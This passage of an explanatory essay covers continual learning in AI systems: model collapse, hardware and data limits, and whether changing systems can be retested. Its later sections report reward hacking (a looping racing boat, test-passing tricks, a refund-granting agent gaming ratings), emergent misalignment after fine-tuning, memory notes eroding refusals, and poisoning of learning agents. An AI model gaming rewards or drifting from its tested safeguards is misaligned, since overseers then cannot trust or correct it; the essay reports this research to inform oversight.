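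Each argument is right about a different kind of knowledge. A closed system can keep improving at mathematics, programming and games as long as it has enough computing power and can check the results. But if its data isn't enough to determine whether a new drug damages the liver, somebody has to run an experiment to find out.

Outside checks can bring in new information, though often slowly. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits if the chance of success is 1%. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed, in a simple statistical model, that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can help a model that trains on its own output. But in the long run the model converges on what the verifier knows, so it would probably inherit the verifier's mistakes.

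### Model collapse

Without such a check, training on generated data can destroy information. Suppose one name in 1,000 in the training data is a particular rare surname, and a model generates 1,000 names to train its successor. The chance that the rare surname is missing is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

If each model exactly copies the name frequencies in the data it learns from, a name missing from that data can never return. Over many generations, rare names disappear first, and eventually only one remains.

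In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original articles less well and produced some text that the first would never have written, a decline the researchers called model collapse. The fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers by describing something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

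When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in 10% of the original data at each generation, their models' performance declined only slightly. Those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that such experiments usually made an unrealistic assumption, that each generation's data replace the last. They trained a series of small models on children's stories. Replacing the stories each time made later models worse, while adding the generated stories to the original ones did not. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, each generation's contribution shrinks, and the total error is at most

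$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

times the error of the first generation. The size of the dataset is only part of the explanation, because models still got worse, though more slowly, on growing datasets that contained no original stories.

The result is encouraging but limited. The largest of these language models had only 125 million weights, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention another experiment in which a different network got worse quickly even though the original pictures stayed in the dataset.

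Later work has mostly refined the conditions under which models collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share of real data has to stay high enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of data changes. It adds that biased sample selection can speed up collapse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study of simple networks, predicts that generated data can settle into an orderly pattern instead of degrading, although its results may not carry over to more realistic networks. Training on generated data can therefore cause collapse if done carelessly, but collapse is not inevitable.

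### Why progress is uneven

AI can be slow to learn a task even when the results are easy to check. It is easy to check whether an online order arrived or a tax return went in, yet Patel observes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that computer use has improved much more slowly than coding and maths. He gives several possible reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data. The one he thinks people underrate is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it a huge number of times from the same starting point.

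A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and ask each to add the same feature, but the agents can't all practise buying a kettle on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but so far this has taken a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies itself.

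Copies are much harder to make for other kinds of work. A lawyer may wait two years to find out whether she won a case, and she can't go back and try a different opening statement before the same jury. If she wins, it is unclear which of her hundreds of decisions made the difference. Running a business or an election campaign raises the same problems. With present training methods, a system needs many attempts to learn a little, so these methods are poorly suited to work that offers only a few.

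According to Patel, the major laboratories are betting that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks will acquire general skills and then learn the rest within its context. He calls this an open empirical question. *Absolute Zero* offers some support, since its model improved at maths after practising only on code. But maths and short programs are far more like each other than either is like an election campaign. Patel's evidence against the bet is also thin. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse when people use them with longer contexts than they trained on, and admits that he may be reading too much into it.

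### Gaming the reward

A check that is easy to run and repeat can still reward the wrong behaviour. In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained on a boat-racing game, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, crashing and catching fire as it went. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking.

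Training makes such tricks more common because it reinforces whatever earned the reward. Suppose a coding model attempts a task 100 times, solving it once and passing the tests with a trick once. Both attempts earn the same reward, so training makes both approaches more likely. If the task is too hard for the model to solve, only the tricks earn a reward. Harder tasks can therefore lead to more cheating unless the tests improve too.

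Zhao and colleagues took precautions against this. When the model had to reconstruct a hidden program from examples, it was given only half of them, and Python tested its program on the other half, so a program that only listed the outputs it had been given would fail. They also avoided using a neural network to grade answers, because a model can learn to write wrong answers that such a network marks as correct.

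The reward for creating tasks could still, in principle, favor tasks that teach the model little. If the model wrote a program and could only guess the last digit of its output, it would succeed about one time in ten and earn a reward of 0.9. Majority voting has a simpler loophole, because a model that answers "7" to every question always agrees with itself and gets the full reward. People can close loopholes like these, but only if they foresee them or notice them afterwards.

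### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton argue that AI relies too heavily on human data and should learn mainly from the results of its own actions, over months or years. They propose measurements of the world as a broader source of rewards. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, while the user's comments help determine which measurements count.

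Zuo and colleagues describe majority voting as a first step towards this kind of learning. The resemblance is limited because a vote among a model's own answers doesn't measure anything in the world. Measurements would supply the information that a closed system lacks, but a system can game them too. For example, an assistant rewarded for longer sleep might recommend sleeping pills.

In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a design for how a system might decide what to learn. One part learns by observing, a second learns by acting, and a controller switches between them. A child does something similar when she watches her brother build a block tower, tries it herself, and looks again after hers falls. The controller would take over decisions that engineers now make, such as which data to train on and when to stop. But it would need a standard for what is worth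 learning, and people would have to supply that standard or design a process that produces it.

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Khurram Javed want agents to learn from their own experience and call synthetic data "a big mistake". This may be because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator. A customer-service agent that practises on imaginary customers learns from another model's predictions of how customers behave. If real customers are angrier or less clear, more practice on imaginary ones won't reveal the difference.

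Checking can make synthetic data valuable. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and in some cases better than the full set of human-written data. Genewein and colleagues think models may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by generating their own through interaction, both in simulations and in the real world.

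The dispute is partly about what counts as synthetic. No person played AlphaZero's training games, but the rules of chess determined every result, so practice games were as good as real ones. No such rules determine what a customer will do, so a simulated customer can differ from a real one. An agent could still learn the basics from simulated customers and correct its habits with real ones, much as pilots train in simulators before they fly. How much real experience it would then need depends on how wrong the simulation was, which can be discovered only by working with real customers.

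## What limits do chips, power and data set today?

An agent that learns from real customers needs hardware that can both store what it has learned and keep changing it. Answering questions takes one copy of the weights, which the chips only read. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte. Training it with Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights, takes about 16 terabytes in a common setup:

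| What the computer stores for each weight | Bytes | Total for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy of the weight | 2 | 2 TB |
| The gradient (how the latest examples suggest changing it) | 2 | 2 TB |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 | 4 TB |
| A running average of recent gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| A running average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |

Adam uses the two averages to set the size of each change. It needs the precise copy because many changes are too small to register in two bytes. Training also takes more memory to store intermediate results until it has updated the weights.

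Computation is less of a constraint than memory. If a model uses all its weights for every token, it needs about two operations per weight to process a token when answering and about six when training. For a model with a trillion weights, training once on the 100,000 tokens a user might produce in a day would take $6\times10^{17}$ operations, or two and a half minutes on a chip that sustains $4\times10^{15}$ operations a second. About 1,700 such chips could do this daily for a million users. Replay or repeated practice would multiply the computation, perhaps by ten or a hundred.

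### A personal copy for every user

If each of a million users had a personal copy of the weights, the copies would take up

$$10^{6}\times10^{12}\text{ bytes}=10^{18}\text{ bytes}=1\text{ exabyte}$$

*Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) puts the memory of a high-end AI chip at 288 gigabytes. Each one-terabyte copy would therefore occupy four chips, and a million copies would occupy four million. If one user in twenty was active at a time, a company could keep the idle copies in cheaper storage and would need 200,000 chips. But a single flash card that reads 4 gigabytes a second would need more than four minutes to load a copy.

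A small add-on module, or adapter, avoids most of this. The usual kind leaves a layer's table of weights $W$ frozen and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold 320,000. Suppose a user's adapters contain a billion weights, a thousandth of the model. They take up 2 gigabytes, so a million users need 2 petabytes, or 1/500 of an exabyte. Training them takes about 16 gigabytes of memory per user on top of the shared model.

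In exchange, each adapter can change its layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 10,000. That is probably enough to learn a company's date format but may not be enough to learn a new profession. Training an adapter also reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, because the algorithm still has to run the whole model and trace errors back through it. Adapters don't prevent forgetting either, as Lin and colleagues found when they taught a model new facts. What one user's adapter learns about a software bug is also unavailable to other users unless the developer passes it on.

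### Memory for long contexts

Keeping experience in the context takes a lot of memory too. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) gives the size of this store as

$$2\cdot B\cdot n_l\cdot n_{kv}\cdot d_h\cdot L\cdot b$$

where $B$ is the number of requests, $n_l$ the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value pairs per layer, $d_h$ the length of each list, $L$ the number of tokens and $b$ the bytes per number. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 pairs each and lists of 128 numbers, so at two bytes per number, each token takes

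$$2\times80\times8\times128\times2 = 327{,}680\text{ bytes}$$

This is the source of Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than a single chip holds. A million users with that many tokens each would need a third of an exabyte.

Even short contexts limit how many people a chip can serve. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of a model with 32 billion weights on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 64 gigabytes, and each request with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 2 gigabytes, so the chip can handle at most eight requests at once. Newer designs use less memory per request by storing fewer or shorter lists. Servers can also process a text once for everyone whose request begins with it, as *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains. This helps when employees share a staff handbook, but not with each employee's own history.

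### Why moving data sets the speed

A model can read a prompt's tokens all at once, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read all the weights and the user's stored context, according to *TileLens* (2026).

Suppose four processors share the trillion-weight model. The newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked beside the processor, can deliver about 16 terabytes a second to each processor. Reading the weights once takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds if each processor performs $10^{16}$ operations a second, so with one user the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time.

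Developers avoid this waste by serving many users together. The chips read the weights once and use them for the next token of every user's answer. This works only if the users share weights. If a million users each had a personal copy, the chips would have to read a separate terabyte for each user's next token. Adapters keep most of the benefit because the large frozen part is still shared. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces the reading for one user, but a large group of users may together need most of the weights.

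The gap between chips' arithmetic speed and memory speed has been growing. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold. They also found that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023.

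One proposed remedy, high-bandwidth flash, would favour frozen models. It stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. *SlipStream* (2026) reports that it has 16 times the capacity of HBM and a similar reading speed, but writes 100 to 1,000 times more slowly. Flash also wears out when rewritten, so Ma and Patterson recommend it for data that rarely change, such as the weights of a released model. It could perhaps still work for a model that updated its weights once a night, but not for training that changes every weight after each batch of examples. It might be more practical to keep the shared weights in flash and the personal adapters in HBM.

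### Memory, chips and power in late 2026

Memory makers can't meet demand. In October 2026, SK Hynix, which supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Nvidia, warned that the shortage could last through 2030. Customers had already contracted for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung had sold all the HBM4 it could make in 2027, and SK Hynix estimated demand for HBM at about twice the supply (CNews, 2026, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*).

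These companies profit from high prices and have some interest in warning of shortages, but they are also spending heavily. Samsung planned to raise its investment by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*. New factories take years to build. A $13 billion SK Hynix plant is not due to start production until 2030, Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports. Samsung also says the next generations of HBM need larger chips with more layers, which limits how many it can make.

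HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory space. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive's estimate that in 2027 HBM could make up nearly 30% of the industry's output of DRAM, the main type of working memory. AI data centres were expected to take about 70% of the DRAM supply in 2026.

The memory shortage limits the output of AI chips, and so does packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a lack of packaging capacity has repeatedly held back production. Finished chips also need electricity, and if each uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt data centre can run about 670,000 of them. With 288 gigabytes of memory each, these chips hold about 190 petabytes, less than a fifth of what a million personal copies would need.

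The shortage could still end sooner than the companies expect. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, points to the risk of overcapacity. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, which Ganglani links to fears that AI spending would slow.

### How fast computing power is growing

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into a growth rate for "effective compute", which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. The five-year figures below assume each trend continues unchanged.

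| Trend | Growth per year | Growth over five years | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 8 times | Manufacturing limits and costlier research |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 98 times | Revenue that fails to keep up |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 243 times | A shortage of further improvements |
| All three | 11.25 times | 180,000 times | |

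They round the total down to 10 times a year and call this conservative, since another estimate puts algorithmic progress alone at about 6 times a year. But small errors compound, so if each of the three rates were a fifth lower, the five-year total would be about 6,300 times instead of 180,000 times.

The growth in spending has the clearest limit. If spending keeps growing 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $10 billion on hardware now would spend nearly $1 trillion in five years and $95 trillion in ten, which is most of the world's current annual output. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending doesn't grow. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

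The growth in computing power per dollar is the oldest of these trends, at about six decades, but sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. It is also a poor guide to memory prices. At 1.5 times a year, the computing power a dollar buys should more than double in two years, yet high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became more expensive between 2023 and 2025. Models limited by memory will therefore probably improve more slowly than one would expect from the growth in computing power per dollar.

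### How much text is left

Larger models have usually needed more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much text people have made public. The estimate starts with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, at roughly 7,000 bytes a page and 4 bytes a token. Allowing for uncertainty, this gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

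Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* then adjusts the total for quality and repetition. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but a model can read the same text several times, which the paper counts as equivalent to having three to five times as much. Keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times, for example, gives about 300 trillion tokens. This is also the paper's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

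The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion after about four years, so Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock around 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Later work has tried to get more out of the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit falls quickly after that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated training on the same text with larger models, stronger safeguards against memorisation and groups of separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, this method reached a quality that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match. The paper predicts a similar saving at larger scales.

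OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that developers have used the public text that was easy to get and will turn to private data. But they would need permission to train on it.

### How much less a child needs

People learn language from far less data than language models do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives about 100 million words by age 13.

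AI models need "thousands to millions" of times as much data as people, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Patel's website. It estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, which is 75,000 times the human figure. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel puts the gap at a million times, but that would require 200 trillion training tokens, so the essay's range fits its numbers better.

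Even that range compares how much each learner takes in, not how much each needs to learn the same thing. A leading model is trained on law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which is more than any one person knows. *Reading Without a Reader* makes a narrower comparison, using a grammar test on which guessing scores about 50%. A model with 410 million weights scored 80.5% after training on about 2,300 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. The paper presents this only as an illustration, because children also see, act and talk with people.

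Frank's study suggests that the rate of learning differs too. He analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, using a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow with age as

$$\text{odds}\propto t^{\kappa}$$

Between 18 and 24 months, the odds rise by a third if $\kappa$ is 1 and about 24-fold if it is 11. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, while the equivalent figure for small language models trained on speech to children was around 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

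This looks like the cumulative learning that Lampinen finds missing in machines. The evidence is limited because it relies on parents' reports and small models, and children's brains also mature during these years. Frank notes that models trained specifically to learn new words quickly might do better.

### Can scale close the gap?

The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that unfair comparisons account for most of the gap between how much data people and deep learning systems need to learn a task. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours already has nearly two decades of experience with objects and motion. The essay cites an experiment in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when researchers disguised its objects so that familiar cues no longer helped.

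Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't remove the gap, because no known algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also doubts that the quantity of sensory data explains human intelligence, because people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight matters.

Evolution can explain part of the difference. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, so it can't contain anything like a trained model's terabytes of weights. It could still supply a good learning method, useful instincts and rewards such as curiosity.

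Size may help as well. The brain has roughly 150 trillion connections, and larger models need less data. A standard formula for a language model's error is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When a developer divides computing power optimally between size and data, the middle term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The data could then shrink by a factor of

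$$1.82^{1/0.28}\approx8.5$$

The essay on Patel's website rounds this to ten and concludes that size alone can't close a gap of thousands or more. But the formula describes current training methods, so it doesn't limit other methods. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that such methods will exist but will use more computing power. They could use it for simulated practice, for example, which Patel calls dreaming and which has worked in games such as Minecraft.

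### The brain's energy and computation

The brain uses about 20 watts, but how much it computes is far less certain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discussed an estimate based on $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, with each signal equivalent to 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low values together gives $10^{13}$ operations a second, and multiplying the high values gives $10^{17}$.

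An AI chip that performs $10^{16}$ operations a second on a kilowatt falls within that range. Per operation, the brain could be anywhere from 20 times less efficient than the chip to 500 times more efficient, so the common claim that the brain is far more efficient is unproven.

Over an 18-year education, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. Training a model that uses all of its trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9\times10^{25}$ operations. Chips that perform $4\times10^{15}$ operations a second per kilowatt would need over 6 million kilowatt-hours for this, about 2,000 times as much energy as the brain. The brain performs somewhere between $6\times10^{21}$ and $6\times10^{25}$ operations in those 18 years, so the training run uses between about 1.6 and 16,000 times as much computation. A better learning method might therefore save an enormous amount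 of computing power or hardly any.

### What money can buy

More spending can ease shortages of memory, chips and power, although a factory ordered today may not help for several years. It can also make up for models' poor sample efficiency when many people need the same skill and share the cost of teaching it. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and grading rules, in an industry that earns billions of dollars a year.

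Experience with rare tasks is harder to buy because so little of it exists. Suppose a small firm files an unusual customs form forty times a year, and the customs office rejects it for reasons only one official there knows. A new clerk might learn what the official wants after three or four rejections. A model that needs thousands of examples would have to wait decades for them, however many chips the firm bought. Keeping notes would help the model, but changing its weights usefully after so few examples would require a better learning method.

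## Can a system that keeps changing still be tested and overseen?

If the firm's assistant did learn from a few rejected customs forms, it would no longer be quite the system its developer had tested. Safety testing today assumes that people will use the same model that evaluators examined. Before release, evaluators ask the model thousands of questions, try to trick it into helping with crimes, and record how often it refuses. The weights then stay frozen, so the results should still apply a year later. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* points out that much research on making models behave as intended depends on the same assumption.

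Suppose a developer tests a legal assistant in January. It keeps clients' documents separate, warns lawyers when a tax scheme may be illegal, and refuses to help hide evidence. A law firm then uses it for a year, and it learns from every draft and correction. The partners always delete its warnings, so it stops writing them. Reusing old contracts saves time, so it does that more often, and eventually copies a confidential price from one client's contract into another's. Nobody attacked the assistant, and each lesson looked reasonable at the time. But the evaluators tested $(\theta_0, s_0)$, the original weights and an empty notebook, and by December the lawyers are using $(\theta_n, s_n)$, the weights and notebook after a year of learning.

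This can happen even if the weights stay the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an assistant that can retrieve the wrong client's budget once similar entries pile up in its memory, and an agent that worked reliably for weeks until its harness compressed its notes. Repeated summarising can also distort a note, turning "prefers short emails" into "dislikes email".

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

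In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers, and tested it on 44 unrelated questions. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misbehaviour, and they did so in every field. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice caused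 slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot.

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better.

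Visible misbehaviour appeared only when about a quarter of the health advice examples, or three quarters of the code examples, were bad. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reversed almost all of it. Ordinary text written by people caused broad misbehaviour only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the retrained one had become slightly incoherent. Training an assistant on a law firm's files is therefore unlikely to cause the kind of broad misbehaviour that Betley's data did.

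Models also differ in how easily this happens. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after. They scored each change as

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour. A model that deceived in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the two newest models had the lowest scores. Newer models may be more robust, but the method of training reached only part of Qwen's unusual design, which could also explain its result. Ministral lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence.

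The results depended heavily on the choice of test questions. On the eight questions that researchers usually ask, models trained on insecure code showed no misbehaviour on average, although their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. A developer who retested with only those eight questions would have found nothing wrong.

Harmless data can weaken safety too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) trained models on just 100 ordinary instructions and answers. Even with the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training, more than 52% of the harmful requests in a standard test then succeeded. A filter for harmful content would not catch such examples, because they contain none. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting and tries the usual remedies.

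Thorough testing before an update can't guarantee how a model will behave afterwards either, if the tests use only the model's answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, even for harmless updates. Their proof shows that an update can change a model's behaviour in ways such tests can't rule out, but not how often this happens by accident.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

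Researchers chose the training data in these experiments, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that learned from their own activity. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes in its context to 54.4% with them, even though the notes were about fixing software.

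In another experiment, an algorithm spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent combined several calls to a model. The best version generated three solutions and tended to select the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. The researchers tried simple fixes in both experiments. They told the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and they added an instruction to consider safety to the selection step.

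| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Learning that changes a model's weights had a similar effect. Models trained with the Absolute Zero method, in which they write their own programming tasks, became less safe as training went on. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

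The notes could drift suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This form of reward gaming begins after release and could continue for weeks between monthly checks.

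The coding result comes from comparing an agent with notes to one without any, so it doesn't show whether the harm came from what the notes said or from having a lot of programming advice in the context. Such studies also need to account for changes in the tasks over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents through long series of harmless tasks and found that these changes could increase unsafe behaviour even in agents without memory. A fair test of drift therefore needs a second agent that does the same work without memory.

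### Poisoned experience

A system that learns from its users also learns from those who want to corrupt it. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said it had tested Tay with many groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the one a coordinated group exploited. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour was learned.

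Today's agents read web pages, emails and documents as well as messages from their users, and any of these could contain text written to mislead them. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such text can keep influencing an agent in later sessions if the agent saves it without checking it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* notes that a model that takes in new information quickly is also easier to steer towards false or harmful beliefs. Misleading a slow learner might take hundreds of planted examples, but an assistant that learns from three or four rejected customs forms could be misled by the same number of forged ones.

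### Retesting and its cost

The obvious remedy is to test the system again after every update. *RADE* (2026) recommends using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and measuring how much the system's decisions have changed between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_x\,[\,g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. If 12 of 1,000 decisions differ between two versions, $D$ is 1.2%, and a person can review those 12. $D$ does not detect changes in the content of answers, so it has to be combined with tests of correctness.

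Comparing each version only with the last one can miss slow drift. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request at first, and each weekly update removes 1% of the remaining refusals. Each change is small, but after a year the model refuses only 59% of harmful requests ($0.99^{52}$). *Thomson* (2026) therefore argues that testing a continually trained model has to establish what has changed since the starting version. Notes, tools and workflows need testing along with the weights, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), and the tests should be separate from those used to choose the update.

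Testing for rare failures takes a lot of computation. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 requests, evaluators need about 3,000 requests without a failure. If a million users each had a model that updated daily, testing every update this way would take 3 billion answers a day. At 500 tokens an answer and a trillion weights per model, the tests would need about 8,700 of the chips described earlier, five times as many as the daily training. A shared update needs only one round of tests, which is a strong argument for shared updates over personal ones.

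Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning than behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern linked to malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though the model still passed every behavioural test. But this method requires access to the model's internal activity, and the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

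### Limits, staged release and rollback

Restricting what can change in a system reduces how much testing it needs. Tablan and colleagues let their banking agents save lessons only after a conversation had ended, so that a confident mistake halfway through could not become a rule. Others propose restricting which sources an agent may learn from. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's notes with a reference record. Each restriction also blocks some useful lessons.

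Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, limit how far training can move the weights themselves. They argue that the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification", because every test report refers to one exact file. Many released models store rounded weights. If the stored value 0.5 stands for everything between 0.45 and 0.55, their method lets training move the weight only within that range. Rounding the weights again restores the released file exactly, and the operator can remove the update by subtracting it.

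A model with 8 billion weights learned six sets of facts this way and kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But Liu and colleagues had to issue a newly rounded file after every second set to make room, and in one run the model's score on new sets fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over the series. They also say that the original test results do not carry over to the updated model, although the method does preserve a tested version to go back to.

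Restoring an earlier version of the system, called rollback, is easy if the operator has kept old copies, but it also discards every good lesson learned since that copy was made. It can't undo the refunds an agent has paid or the disclosure of a confidential price. To remove only a bad lesson, the operator needs a log of what the system learned, when, and from which source. For a law firm, such a log would be full of clients' secrets.

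Developers can also release an update to 1% of users first and wait for complaints. This works for faults that appear quickly and often, but it helps little when each user's copy learns something different, because the first 1% are then testing models that nobody else will use.

### Rules for systems that learn in use

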